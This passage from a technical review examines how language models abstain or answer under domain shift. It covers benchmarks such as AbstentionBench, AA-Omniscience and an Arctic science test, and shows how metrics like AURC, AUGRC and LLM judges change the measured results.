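ASPEST would be difficult to apply to a chatbot because it requires a fixed list of answers, the ability to retrain the model repeatedly, and all the test questions in advance. The labels it collects are also unsuitable for checking a threshold, because the algorithm picks the questions on which the model's confidence is lowest. A developer would need a separate random sample to check the threshold.

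### Adapting a language model while it is in use

A deployed system has to detect a change of domain before anyone can collect labels for the new domain. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a full cycle of monitoring, abstention and retraining on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The models choose from a list of options, as in answering multiple-choice questions or sorting customer requests.

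The monitor measured how far the model's internal representation of each new input was from those of familiar inputs, and it detected a complete change of domain in at least 97% of simulated streams, usually after about a dozen inputs. The system then switched to a stricter threshold, set in advance using two other outside datasets. On MMLU, this cut the share of streams with a risk above the 10% target from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

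A change in how often each option is the correct answer is harder to detect, because every input still looks familiar. Measures based on confidence or internal representations detected almost none of these changes. Counting how often the model picked each option detected 95% of them with the small model and 99% with the larger one. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, respectively.

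For each new domain, Saeed and colleagues then used 300 labeled examples to retrain the model and 160 others to set a new threshold for a risk of at most 10%. The table shows one run of the full procedure.

| New domain | 0.6B model: accuracy | 0.6B model: coverage, risk | 4B model: accuracy | 4B model: coverage, risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banking requests | 56% | 0%, – | 68% | 0%, – |
| financial news posts | 60% | 1%, 40% | 70% | 7%, 27% |
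| requests that often fit no listed option | 89% | 45%, 5% | 96% | 67%, 4% |

The new thresholds worked only where the retrained model was already accurate. On banking requests, no threshold passed the check, so the system declined every request. The high risks on financial posts are very imprecise because they come from only 5 and 22 answered posts, but a threshold that lets through so few answers is of little use. Saeed and colleagues themselves call certification on 160 examples fragile.

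The procedure also set aside 80 labeled examples to test whether retraining had helped, and kept the new version only if the improvement was statistically convincing. The small model's gains of 11 to 33 percentage points easily passed this test. The larger model's gains on financial posts were only 2.5 to 7.5 points, too small to confirm with 80 examples, so the procedure rejected the update in all three runs. Its final accuracy on those posts was 66%, compared with 69% to 73% for methods that always kept the update. Grading more answers would have made the test more sensitive, but the total number of labels was fixed, so fewer would have been left for training.

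## Tests of released chat and reasoning models across subjects

A company that builds on a released chatbot inherits the tendency to abstain that the developer gave it, and outsiders rarely know which questions shaped that tendency. Researchers who test these models therefore can't compare a source domain with a new one the way Kamath and colleagues did. Instead, they can measure how often a model abstains on different subjects and kinds of question, and how often it is wrong when it answers.

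### AbstentionBench and its older models

Kirichenko and colleagues ran AbstentionBench on 20 models. More than 35,000 of its questions call for abstention, and a language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how the best models perform now, though the comparisons between models stay useful for longer.

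Abstention recall depended heavily on the dataset. It was almost perfect on Known Unknowns, whose questions cover topics such as future events and unsolved problems. It was close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical multiple-choice questions from which the researchers had deleted all patient information. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, average recall ranged from 53% on questions with false premises to 95% on questions whose answers may have changed since training.

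Some of this variation remains even when the reason for abstaining is the same. Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary exam questions and deleted the text before the final question, which left the model without the facts it needed. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's recall on the incomplete questions. (Their paper doesn't describe the history set, which they presumably made in the same way.)

| Source of the incomplete questions | Format | Abstention recall |
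|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | open-ended | 91% |
| MMLU (mathematics) | multiple choice | 70% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | multiple choice | 53% |
| MMLU (history) | multiple choice | 38% |

Format may explain part of the gap, since listed options encourage the model to answer and GSM8K has none. But the three multiple-choice sets also differ from each other by up to 32 percentage points, so testing the model on mathematics alone would have made it look much more cautious than it was in history.

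Larger models did hardly any better. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had average abstention recall of 66%, 64% and 68%. Models that answered more questions correctly did not always abstain better either. On the incomplete GSM8K problems, more accurate models had higher recall. On FreshQA's questions about current affairs, more accurate models abstained less, perhaps because they were more likely to have learned an outdated answer. Over-abstention was rare, and on most datasets nearly all of a model's abstentions were on questions it should not have answered.

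### What reasoning training did to abstention

The best-known result from AbstentionBench concerns reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were trained from, so each pair has the same architecture and early training. Accuracy in the table covers only answerable questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
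| DeepSeek R1 Distill, trained from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, trained from it | 80% | 43% |

The paper reports an average drop of 24%, meaning percentage points, as recall fell by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other. More correct answers don't fully explain the loss, because on two sets of open-ended math problems, reasoning training cut recall sharply while slightly lowering Llama 3.3's accuracy, which had been above 97%.

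The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. One incomplete problem was to find how fast the top of a ladder moves as it slides down a wall. The model s1.1 identified the ladder's length as missing, tried lengths of 5 and 6 meters, and finally picked one of the four options. Given only the question "How many bolts in total does it take?", it interpreted the question as being about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered one million. These cases fit Gourabathina and colleagues' idea that a model answers its own question instead of the user's.

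Reading a model's reasoning can help catch such failures, but it also causes false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues had the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, recall rose but precision fell, because the models also voiced doubts about questions they could answer. This was especially true of s1.1, whose developers trained it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Tsvilodub and colleagues' reward for stopping soon after the first mention of missing information targets the same failure, in which a model notices a problem but answers anyway.

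The experiment may have exaggerated the loss. To make s1.1 finish, the researchers added the words "Final Answer" after its reasoning, which may make a model less likely to abstain. They did the same with DeepSeek's model in some runs. These words are unlikely to account for the whole drop, given the earlier evidence that rewards for accuracy suppress abstention, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

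Longer reasoning had less consistent effects than training models to reason. With s1.1, raising the reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved accuracy, but recall stayed the same on GSM8K and fell on another set of unanswerable math problems. OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 63% on the incomplete science questions at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On two mathematics sets, the effort setting changed its recall by at most 3 points.

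Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the models after each training stage, so the results show how abstention changed during training. Each cell gives accuracy, then abstention recall.

| Stage | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before chat training | 42%, 44% | 50%, 49% |
| after training on example replies | 65%, 43% | 70%, 57% |
| after training on preferred replies | 74%, 53% | 79%, 67% |
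| after reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 75%, 51% | 79%, 66% |

The last stage of Tülu's training lowered recall by an average of only 2 points in the small model and 1 in the large one, far less than the drop in the two reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues nonetheless stress that this stage harms abstention. The second stage, which trains a model to prefer one reply over another, accounts for most of the gain in both sizes. Part of the gain may come from training on similar questions, since Tülu's training data included questions from CoCoNot, which also supplies several of AbstentionBench's test sets.

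### Asking a model to abstain

Companies that can't retrain a model can still change its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's question. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that instructs the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient, challenge false assumptions, and ask for clarification when a question is vague. The prompt raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, but the researchers doubt that it improves a model's reasoning about uncertainty. It also describes several of the situations that the benchmark tests, so it may help less when a model should abstain for a reason the developer didn't foresee.

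Newer results on AbstentionBench come mainly from small models. In 2026, Arora and colleagues used part of it to test GracefulRL on a 4-billion-parameter model, and reported F1 instead of recall. Those results can't show whether current leading reasoning models still abstain less than ordinary ones. Another benchmark covers the leading models, but it mostly tests whether they abstain when they lack knowledge, rather than when a question is flawed.

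### Hard factual questions in six fields

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 short factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The questions cover six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. An automated system based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models.

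The models have no search tool or reference text. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted, and two measures follow:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, corresponds to a penalty of *k* = 1. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right, while risk is the share among the questions it answered. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30, its net score is 10, its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%, and its risk is 30/70, or 43%.

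The next table converts results from the 2025 launch into coverage and risk. It leaves out partly right answers, so the coverage figures are slightly too low. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus is calculated from its accuracy and net score.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 88% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 78% | 50% |
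| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 67% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 38% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models and the highest risk. It declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but it answered so few correctly that more than half of its answers were wrong.

Only three of the 36 models in the paper had a net score above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained at the launch that Anthropic's models did well because they guessed less, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well because they answered more questions correctly. Among models with published sizes, larger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. This agrees with AbstentionBench's results, although the two benchmarks test different reasons for abstaining.

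The best model also varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that companies should choose a model by its results in their own field.

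That advice is sensible, but the paper compares fields only by net score, which alone can't show how abstention changes from one field to another. A model can lead in law because it can answer more legal questions correctly or because it declines more of those it would get wrong. Separating the two would require coverage and risk for each field. The questions are also deliberately hard, so the risk in everyday use should be lower.

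### Current models on the revised benchmark

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models' net scores fell as a result. The hallucination rate should have changed less, because it excludes questions that a model gets right.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate as of 1 November, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, both at high effort. The firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

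The published figures are enough to repeat the earlier conversion for three of the leading models. Some entries are inferred from the net scores, which were 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model and effort | Right | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum) | 68% | 69% | 90% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 65% | 50% | 83% | 21% |
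| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 11% | 63% | 7% |

All three models had much lower risk than the 2025 models, despite being tested on harder questions. Claude Fable 5.1 answered nine questions in ten, and its lower risk came mostly from being able to answer more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon could answer fewer correctly than either Claude model, but it declined most of the questions it would have gotten wrong.

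The better choice between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22*k* per hundred questions and Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 59 − 5*k*. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore scores higher only when *k* is below about 0.5. At *k* = 9, it scores about −130, while Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 14.

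This comparison doesn't prove that Gemini 4 Carbon is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because it gives only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve. Withholding Claude Fable 5.1's least certain answers until coverage fell to 63% might give a risk above or below 7%. A perfect selector would leave no errors at that coverage, since the model gets 68% of the questions right. The effort settings also differ, and one company's "high" may not involve as much reasoning as another's.

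Someone reading GPT-6.2 Astra's answers would see errors less often than its 59% suggests. Artificial Analysis reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. If GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was at least 68%, which was Claude Fable 5.1's score, it got at most 19% of all questions wrong, and its risk was at most about 22%.

Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, had a hallucination rate of only 4% but left many questions without a full answer. Its net score wasn't among the top three, so the score was at most 46 and the model got at most about 48% of the questions right. It must have declined or only partly answered about half of the questions or more. A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it can answer few questions correctly. The lowest rate on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 1%, from a model with only a billion parameters.

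### Removing the right answer in Arctic science

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight recent models detect when every available answer is wrong. They chose Arctic research because its findings often hold only for a particular place, season or population. A statement true of most oceans may be false of the sea in the question, so a model that relies on general knowledge can answer incorrectly without any sign that the question is unusual.

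Language models generated 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers. Each question has four possible answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering." One of the four answers is right in the first version of each question, and the second version differs only in replacing that answer with another wrong one. Each model answered both versions three times at high reasoning effort.

The table shows how often the models abstained. The risk column is for the version with a correct option and is approximated from the published scores.

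| Model | Abstains, right option present | Risk, right option present | Abstains, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 8% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 41% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 32% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 30% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 41% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 40% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 42% | 2.1% |
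| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 48% | 1.5% |

Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average. After a correction for testing eight models, the increase was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Abstention rates differed far more between models, even those from the same company. ChatGPT Astra declined most questions whether or not the right answer was present, while the two ChatGPT 5.6 models declined almost none.

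Frequent abstention didn't always make the remaining answers more reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to answer nearly half of the questions that had a correct option, yet 41% of the answers it gave were wrong, about the same as for the Gemini models, which declined 6%. ChatGPT Astra's abstentions look much more useful, since only 8% of the answers it gave were wrong.

But even ChatGPT Astra seems to have depended on the right option being there. It chose that option in about 34% of its responses and a wrong one in about 3%. Without the right option, it chose a wrong one in about 26%. If it still declined the questions it had declined before, then it switched to a wrong answer instead of abstaining on about two-thirds of the questions it had answered correctly. A model that had firmly learned the finding would have detected that it was missing. The model may instead have picked whichever option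 seemed most plausible, which, like MaxProb, works only when one of the options is right.

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention on a question with a correct option as a false abstention, even if the model would have chosen wrongly. ChatGPT Astra's 63% is therefore an upper limit on its over-abstention. The labels are also uncertain because no Arctic scientist checked the questions. A model that chose a supposedly wrong option may have been right if that option is defensible.

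Claude Fable 5.1 attempted about 90% of the factual questions in AA-Omniscience but declined 36% of the Arctic questions in this test that had a right option. The subject isn't the only possible cause, because the Arctic test listed abstention as an answer option, AA-Omniscience mentioned it in the instructions, and the effort settings differed. Still, a developer who used the model's caution on one test to predict its caution on the other would have been badly wrong.

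### When the model can search

AA-Omniscience and the Arctic test measured models working from memory, without the search tools that many chatbots now have. A model that can look up a current fact has no need to decline the question. Jackson and colleagues expect a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge to use such tools more efficiently, because it will search only when it needs to. They suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, may suit work with search tools. Their experiment could not test this plausible hypothesis because the models had no tools.

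Search also adds a new way to fail, since the pages it finds may not contain the answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's repeated answers usually agreed even when the passages were inadequate or misleading. A model that rarely hallucinates when answering from memory may therefore still fail to abstain when its search finds nothing useful.

### Why scores change from one release to the next

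Hallucination rates changed considerably within a year, and some rose. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of 81% at high effort in November 2025. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra later had a rate of 59% on the revised benchmark. Google's rates changed more. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives Gemini 3 Pro a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's, which together imply a hallucination rate of roughly 85%. The two Gemini 4 models had rates of 11% and 4%. Anthropic's models had the lowest rates at the benchmark's launch in 2025, but a year later the company's most accurate model on the November leaderboard had a rate of about 69%.

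These changes are too large for the benchmark's revision to explain, but the scores can't show what caused them, because a new release may differ from the old one in its training data, rewards and default instructions at once. Wei and colleagues' training experiments make the reward for abstaining a plausible cause, but nobody outside the companies can check whether it was the cause here.

Some of the other comparisons support conclusions about cause. Kirichenko and colleagues' pairs of models differ only in their later training, and the Tülu versions differ by one training stage at a time, so the change in recall must come from that training, apart from any effect of how the researchers ran the models. This result reflects a particular set of data and rewards and may not apply to reasoning training in general. In the Arctic test, the two versions of a question differ in only one option,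 so removing the right answer caused the 5-point rise in abstention. The cause of the 63-point spread between models has not been identified.

A chatbot's answers can also change while the product's name stays the same. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Most answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot clearly failed to answer consistently over time. A single day's test would have missed this variation, but even daily tests don't show whether it comes from chance in generating the text, new search results or an update the company made without changing the name.

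For a developer who uses such a model over the internet, an update can have much the same effect as a change of domain. Even if users ask the same questions as before, an abstention rule fitted to the old version's answers may let through more errors from the new version.

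## How grading and metrics change the results

A confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones equally well in two domains and still get very different results in published comparisons. This can happen because the questions in the new domain are harder, the summary measure weights errors oddly, or the grader makes more mistakes in one domain than in the other.

### A harder domain lowers coverage by itself

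Suppose that in each of two domains, a score flags 60% of a system's right answers and 10% of its wrong answers as safe. The system gets 80% of all questions right in the easier domain and 65% in the harder one. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions in each domain.

| | Easier domain | Harder domain |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 650 |
| Right answers flagged as safe | 480 | 390 |
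| Wrong answers flagged as safe | 20 | 35 |
| Coverage | 50% | 42.5% |
| Accuracy of the flagged answers | 96% | 92% |

The score is equally good in both domains, but the flagged answers meet a 95% accuracy target only in the easier one. The reason is clearest in odds:

odds that a flagged answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers flagged ÷ share of wrong answers flagged)

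The last ratio is 6 in both domains, so selection raises the odds of a right answer from 4:1 to 24:1 in the easier domain and from about 1.9:1 to about 11:1 in the harder one. A 95% accuracy target requires odds of 19:1. To reach it in the harder domain, selection would have to accept right answers at more than ten times the rate of wrong ones.

Coverage at a target accuracy depends on both the quality of the confidence score and the difficulty of the domain, so the fall from 62.1% to 20.7% that Alves and Vermeersch found on new datasets reflects both. Researchers could estimate each effect by giving wrong answers in the familiar test more weight, until right answers make up the same share as in the new domain, and then recomputing coverage. The coverage lost in this step is due to difficulty, and any further loss in the new domain is due to the score.

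### What ROC-AUC leaves out

ROC-AUC doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on how right answers rank against wrong ones, not on how many there are of each. But it weights all pairs equally, so it can hide errors among the highest scores, as it did for the token probabilities in Alves and Vermeersch's tests.

Two confidence scores can have the same ROC-AUC but very different coverage at a given accuracy. Suppose a system gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Score A ranks eight wrong answers first, then all the right answers, then the other 32 wrong ones. Score B ranks 48 right answers first, then all the wrong ones, then the last 12 right ones. Both have a ROC-AUC of 0.80, because each ranks the right answer higher in 80% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With score A, accuracy peaks at about 88%, so coverage at 95% accuracy is zero. With score B, it is 50%,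 because 48 of the first 50 answers are right.

A similar problem affects any single number that averages over thresholds. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with and without label smoothing, which softens the training targets and which Varshney and colleagues tried as a way to reduce overconfidence. Smoothing slightly lowered risk at high coverage but raised it at low coverage, so the risk-coverage curves crossed. When only 1% of answers were allowed to be wrong, every classifier trained with smoothing had close to zero coverage on ImageNet. Someone who needs that level of accuracy has to look at the low-coverage end of the curve.

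### What is wrong with the usual area

The area under the risk-coverage curve depends on both the system's accuracy and its ranking of answers by confidence, but it gives a few confident errors too much influence. If the highest-scored answer is wrong, risk is 100% at the lowest coverage, 50% after two answers and 33% after three, even if every other answer is right. In a test of ten questions, an error in first place adds 0.29 to the area, compared with 0.01 for an error in last place.

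Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that the area can therefore improve when a system gets worse. They propose replacing risk with generalized risk:

generalized risk = questions answered wrongly ÷ *all* questions

The area under this curve, called AUGRC, is the average share of all questions that the system answers wrongly as the threshold moves. An error's contribution now falls evenly with its rank. With ten questions, it falls from 0.10 in first place to 0.01 in last place. The next table compares two invented systems, with each area calculated as an average over the ten levels of coverage.

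| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong answers | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 7 |
| Accuracy on all ten questions | 80% | 70% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Usual area (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.17 |

System Y is less accurate than the other system and ranks its answers slightly worse, yet it scores better on the usual metric, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), while AUGRC correctly places it second.

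Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and switching from the usual area to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of them. On one dataset, the usual area gave a better result to a method that was worse in both accuracy and ranking, because the other method had made very confident errors on a few images. Those images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the usual area can also magnify labelling mistakes.

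AUGRC does not separate the score from the difficulty of the domain, however. For a large test in which a share *a* of all answers is right, Traub and colleagues derive

AUGRC = (1 − ROC-AUC) · *a*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)²/2

With ROC-AUC fixed at 0.82, AUGRC rises from 0.05 to 0.10 as accuracy falls from 80% to 65%. Comparisons between domains therefore also need accuracy and ROC-AUC. Generalized risk is also a poor measure at a single threshold, because a system can lower it by answering almost no questions. Traub and colleagues use ordinary risk there, because a user who has received an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong.

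Research on language models has begun to use the measure, as in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026). *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes another approach, which rescales the usual area so that a random ranking and a perfect one mark the ends of the scale. This makes results easier to compare across datasets of different difficulty, but it still gives too much weight to confident errors.

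### Right answers that the grader marks wrong

All these measures assume that the grades are correct. Kamath and colleagues checked this by hand in 2020 for two pairs of datasets. For each pair, they sampled 100 errors from the 1,000 that the calibrator had given the highest confidence scores. With NewsQA as the known outside data and TriviaQA as the unknown domain, 62% of the sampled errors were valid alternative answers or spans that differed slightly from the official one. With HotpotQA as the unknown domain, the figure was 34%.

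These shares apply only to the most confident errors, but those errors largely determine whether a system meets a strict target. If the grader marks 10 of 100 answers wrong and six of those are acceptable, the true accuracy is 96% rather than 90%. The difference between 62% and 34% also means exact matching penalized the system more in one new domain than in the other.

Kamath and colleagues also examined 100 questions per pair that the system declined but would have answered correctly. On TriviaQA, 45% of these required the model to link distant references to the same person or thing, sometimes including the article's title. SQuAD and NewsQA passages contain no such long chains of references. Another 16% contained wording unusual in those datasets, such as "said bye bye" for "banned."

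But some of the abstentions were reasonable. In 25% of the TriviaQA cases, the passage didn't contain enough evidence for the answer, so a low score was appropriate even though the model's guess matched the answer key. The same applies to the many HotpotQA questions with only one plausible answer in the passage. Counting these abstentions as over-abstention penalizes a calibrator for giving lucky guesses low scores.

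The number of accepted answers per question also affects measured accuracy. When Alves and Vermeersch graded their familiar questions against one reference answer instead of several, the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. This 7-point drop, with the same questions and model, is nearly half the 16-point drop between their familiar and new datasets.

### Using a language model as the judge

Exact matching can't grade free-form replies, so many recent studies use a language model to judge them. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand, used half of them to develop the judge and tested it on the other half. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, matched the human labels 88% of the time. It detected 83% of the abstentions, and was correct on 86% of the replies it labelled as abstentions.

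Two larger judges had about the same overall accuracy but made different errors. Llama 3.3 70B found only 75% of the abstentions, and 94% of those it reported were real. GPT-4o found 77%, and 96% of those it reported were real. Changing the judge could therefore change a model's measured abstention recall by several points. That is more than the differences between the three sizes of Llama 3.1.

The drops of 20 and 28 points after reasoning training are much larger, but the check on the judge doesn't fully cover them. The hand-labelled replies came from two models that aren't reasoning models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, answering questions from the general datasets rather than the mathematics and science ones. Kirichenko and colleagues' prompt for the judge also included the label saying whether the model should abstain. The prompt warned that this label could be wrong, but the label may still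 have influenced borderline verdicts.

### When the grader and the score both depend on length

Random grading errors do limited damage when researchers compare several scores on one dataset. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that such errors pull every ROC-AUC towards 0.5 but leave the expected order of the scores unchanged, as long as the grades are better than chance. If *r* is the share of "right" grades that are correct and *w* the share of "wrong" grades that are correct, their result simplifies to

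measured ROC-AUC = 0.5 + (true ROC-AUC − 0.5)(*r* + *w* − 1)

Even random grading errors can distort a comparison between domains. Suppose a score's true ROC-AUC is 0.90 in both domains. If every grade in the source domain is correct, the measured value there is also 0.90. If *r* is 0.95 and *w* is 0.75 in the new domain, the measured value is 0.78, so the score appears to transfer badly even though only the grading has changed.

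Grading errors that depend on the length of the answer are worse, because they favour some confidence scores over others. Suppose the reference answer is "Lima" and a model replies, "She was born in Lima, the capital of Peru." A common grader measures word overlap with F1, which is only 0.2 here because eight of the nine words aren't in the reference. With a cut-off of 0.5, the grader marks this right answer wrong. The probability of the whole answer is also low, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each word is one token with a probability of 0.9, the answer "Lima" has a probability of 0.9 and the full sentence has 0.39. Both the F1 and the probability are low only because the answer is long, but the low probability appears to have detected an error.

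Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence scores with seven graders, four datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters each. The ranking of the scores depended on the grader. Answer length alone, used as a confidence score, was competitive under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when language models did the grading. On 450 answers that people had also rated, the language-model graders agreed most closely with the human ratings.

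Length is a particular concern under domain shift because answers may be longer in one domain than in another, just as passage length differed between the 2020 datasets. The overlap cut-off that agreed best with human judgments also varied between datasets, so a fixed cut-off can be stricter in one domain than in another. Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges but advise checking them against human judgments on each new task. They also warn against using the same model to grade answers and produce the confidence score, because the grades and scores may share the same errors.

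### Scores that reward silence

A measure can also reward abstention too much. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would get a net score of 0 on the first version of AA-Omniscience and rank fourth of the 36 models. The most cautious model tested still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

They suggest that a future version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer rather than a full one. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0, while the silent model would stay at 0. The silent model's high rank may still be justified. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, most of those models did more harm than good on these deliberately hard questions.

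*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes needless refusals directly. Half of its 15,000 questions are answerable, and the other half are unanswerable questions from AbstentionBench. A right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, and a needless refusal loses 2. A wrong answer loses *L* points, where *L* depends on how serious the error would be. Language models set *L* by comparing questions in groups of four, and people checked a selection. A model that refused every question would average −0.5 points per question.

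If a needless refusal costs *C* points, a model should answer an answerable question when its chance *p* of being right satisfies

*p* ≥ (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*)

With *L* = 9, the threshold is 0.9 if abstaining carries no penalty and 0.7 if it loses 2 points. With *L* = 2 and *C* = 2, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess. A penalty for abstaining can therefore restore the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticized. The right penalty depends on what a user can do after the model abstains.

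The choice of measure also affects whether reasoning seems to help. Lei and colleagues tested four recent models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 percentage points, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined by 9 to 24 points. On the combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, one model gained 0.03, two hardly changed and one lost 0.06. Half of the benchmark's questions were unanswerable, and a benchmark with fewer of them would probably have favoured reasoning more.

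### What a cross-domain study should report

A study should give the following results for each domain separately and for a realistic mixture of them:

- **Accuracy when the system answers everything**, along with the coverage that a perfect ranking would allow at the target accuracy.
- **Coverage and risk at a threshold fixed on the source domain.** *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) averages the gap between intended and actual risk over a range of targets. Because that average ignores the direction of the gap, the study should also say whether the threshold was too loose or too strict.
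- **Coverage at the target accuracy with the best threshold for that domain**, labelled as a best case.
- **ROC-AUC and the whole risk-coverage curve**, with AUGRC if the study needs a single number for comparing systems on the same questions.
- **The number of answers behind each risk figure.** *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting risk when the system has accepted fewer than 50 answers.
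- **Abstention recall and over-abstention**, next to the results of always answering and always abstaining under the same penalties.
- **The grader's agreement with people**, measured on a sample from every domain that includes confident errors, abstentions, and both short and long answers.
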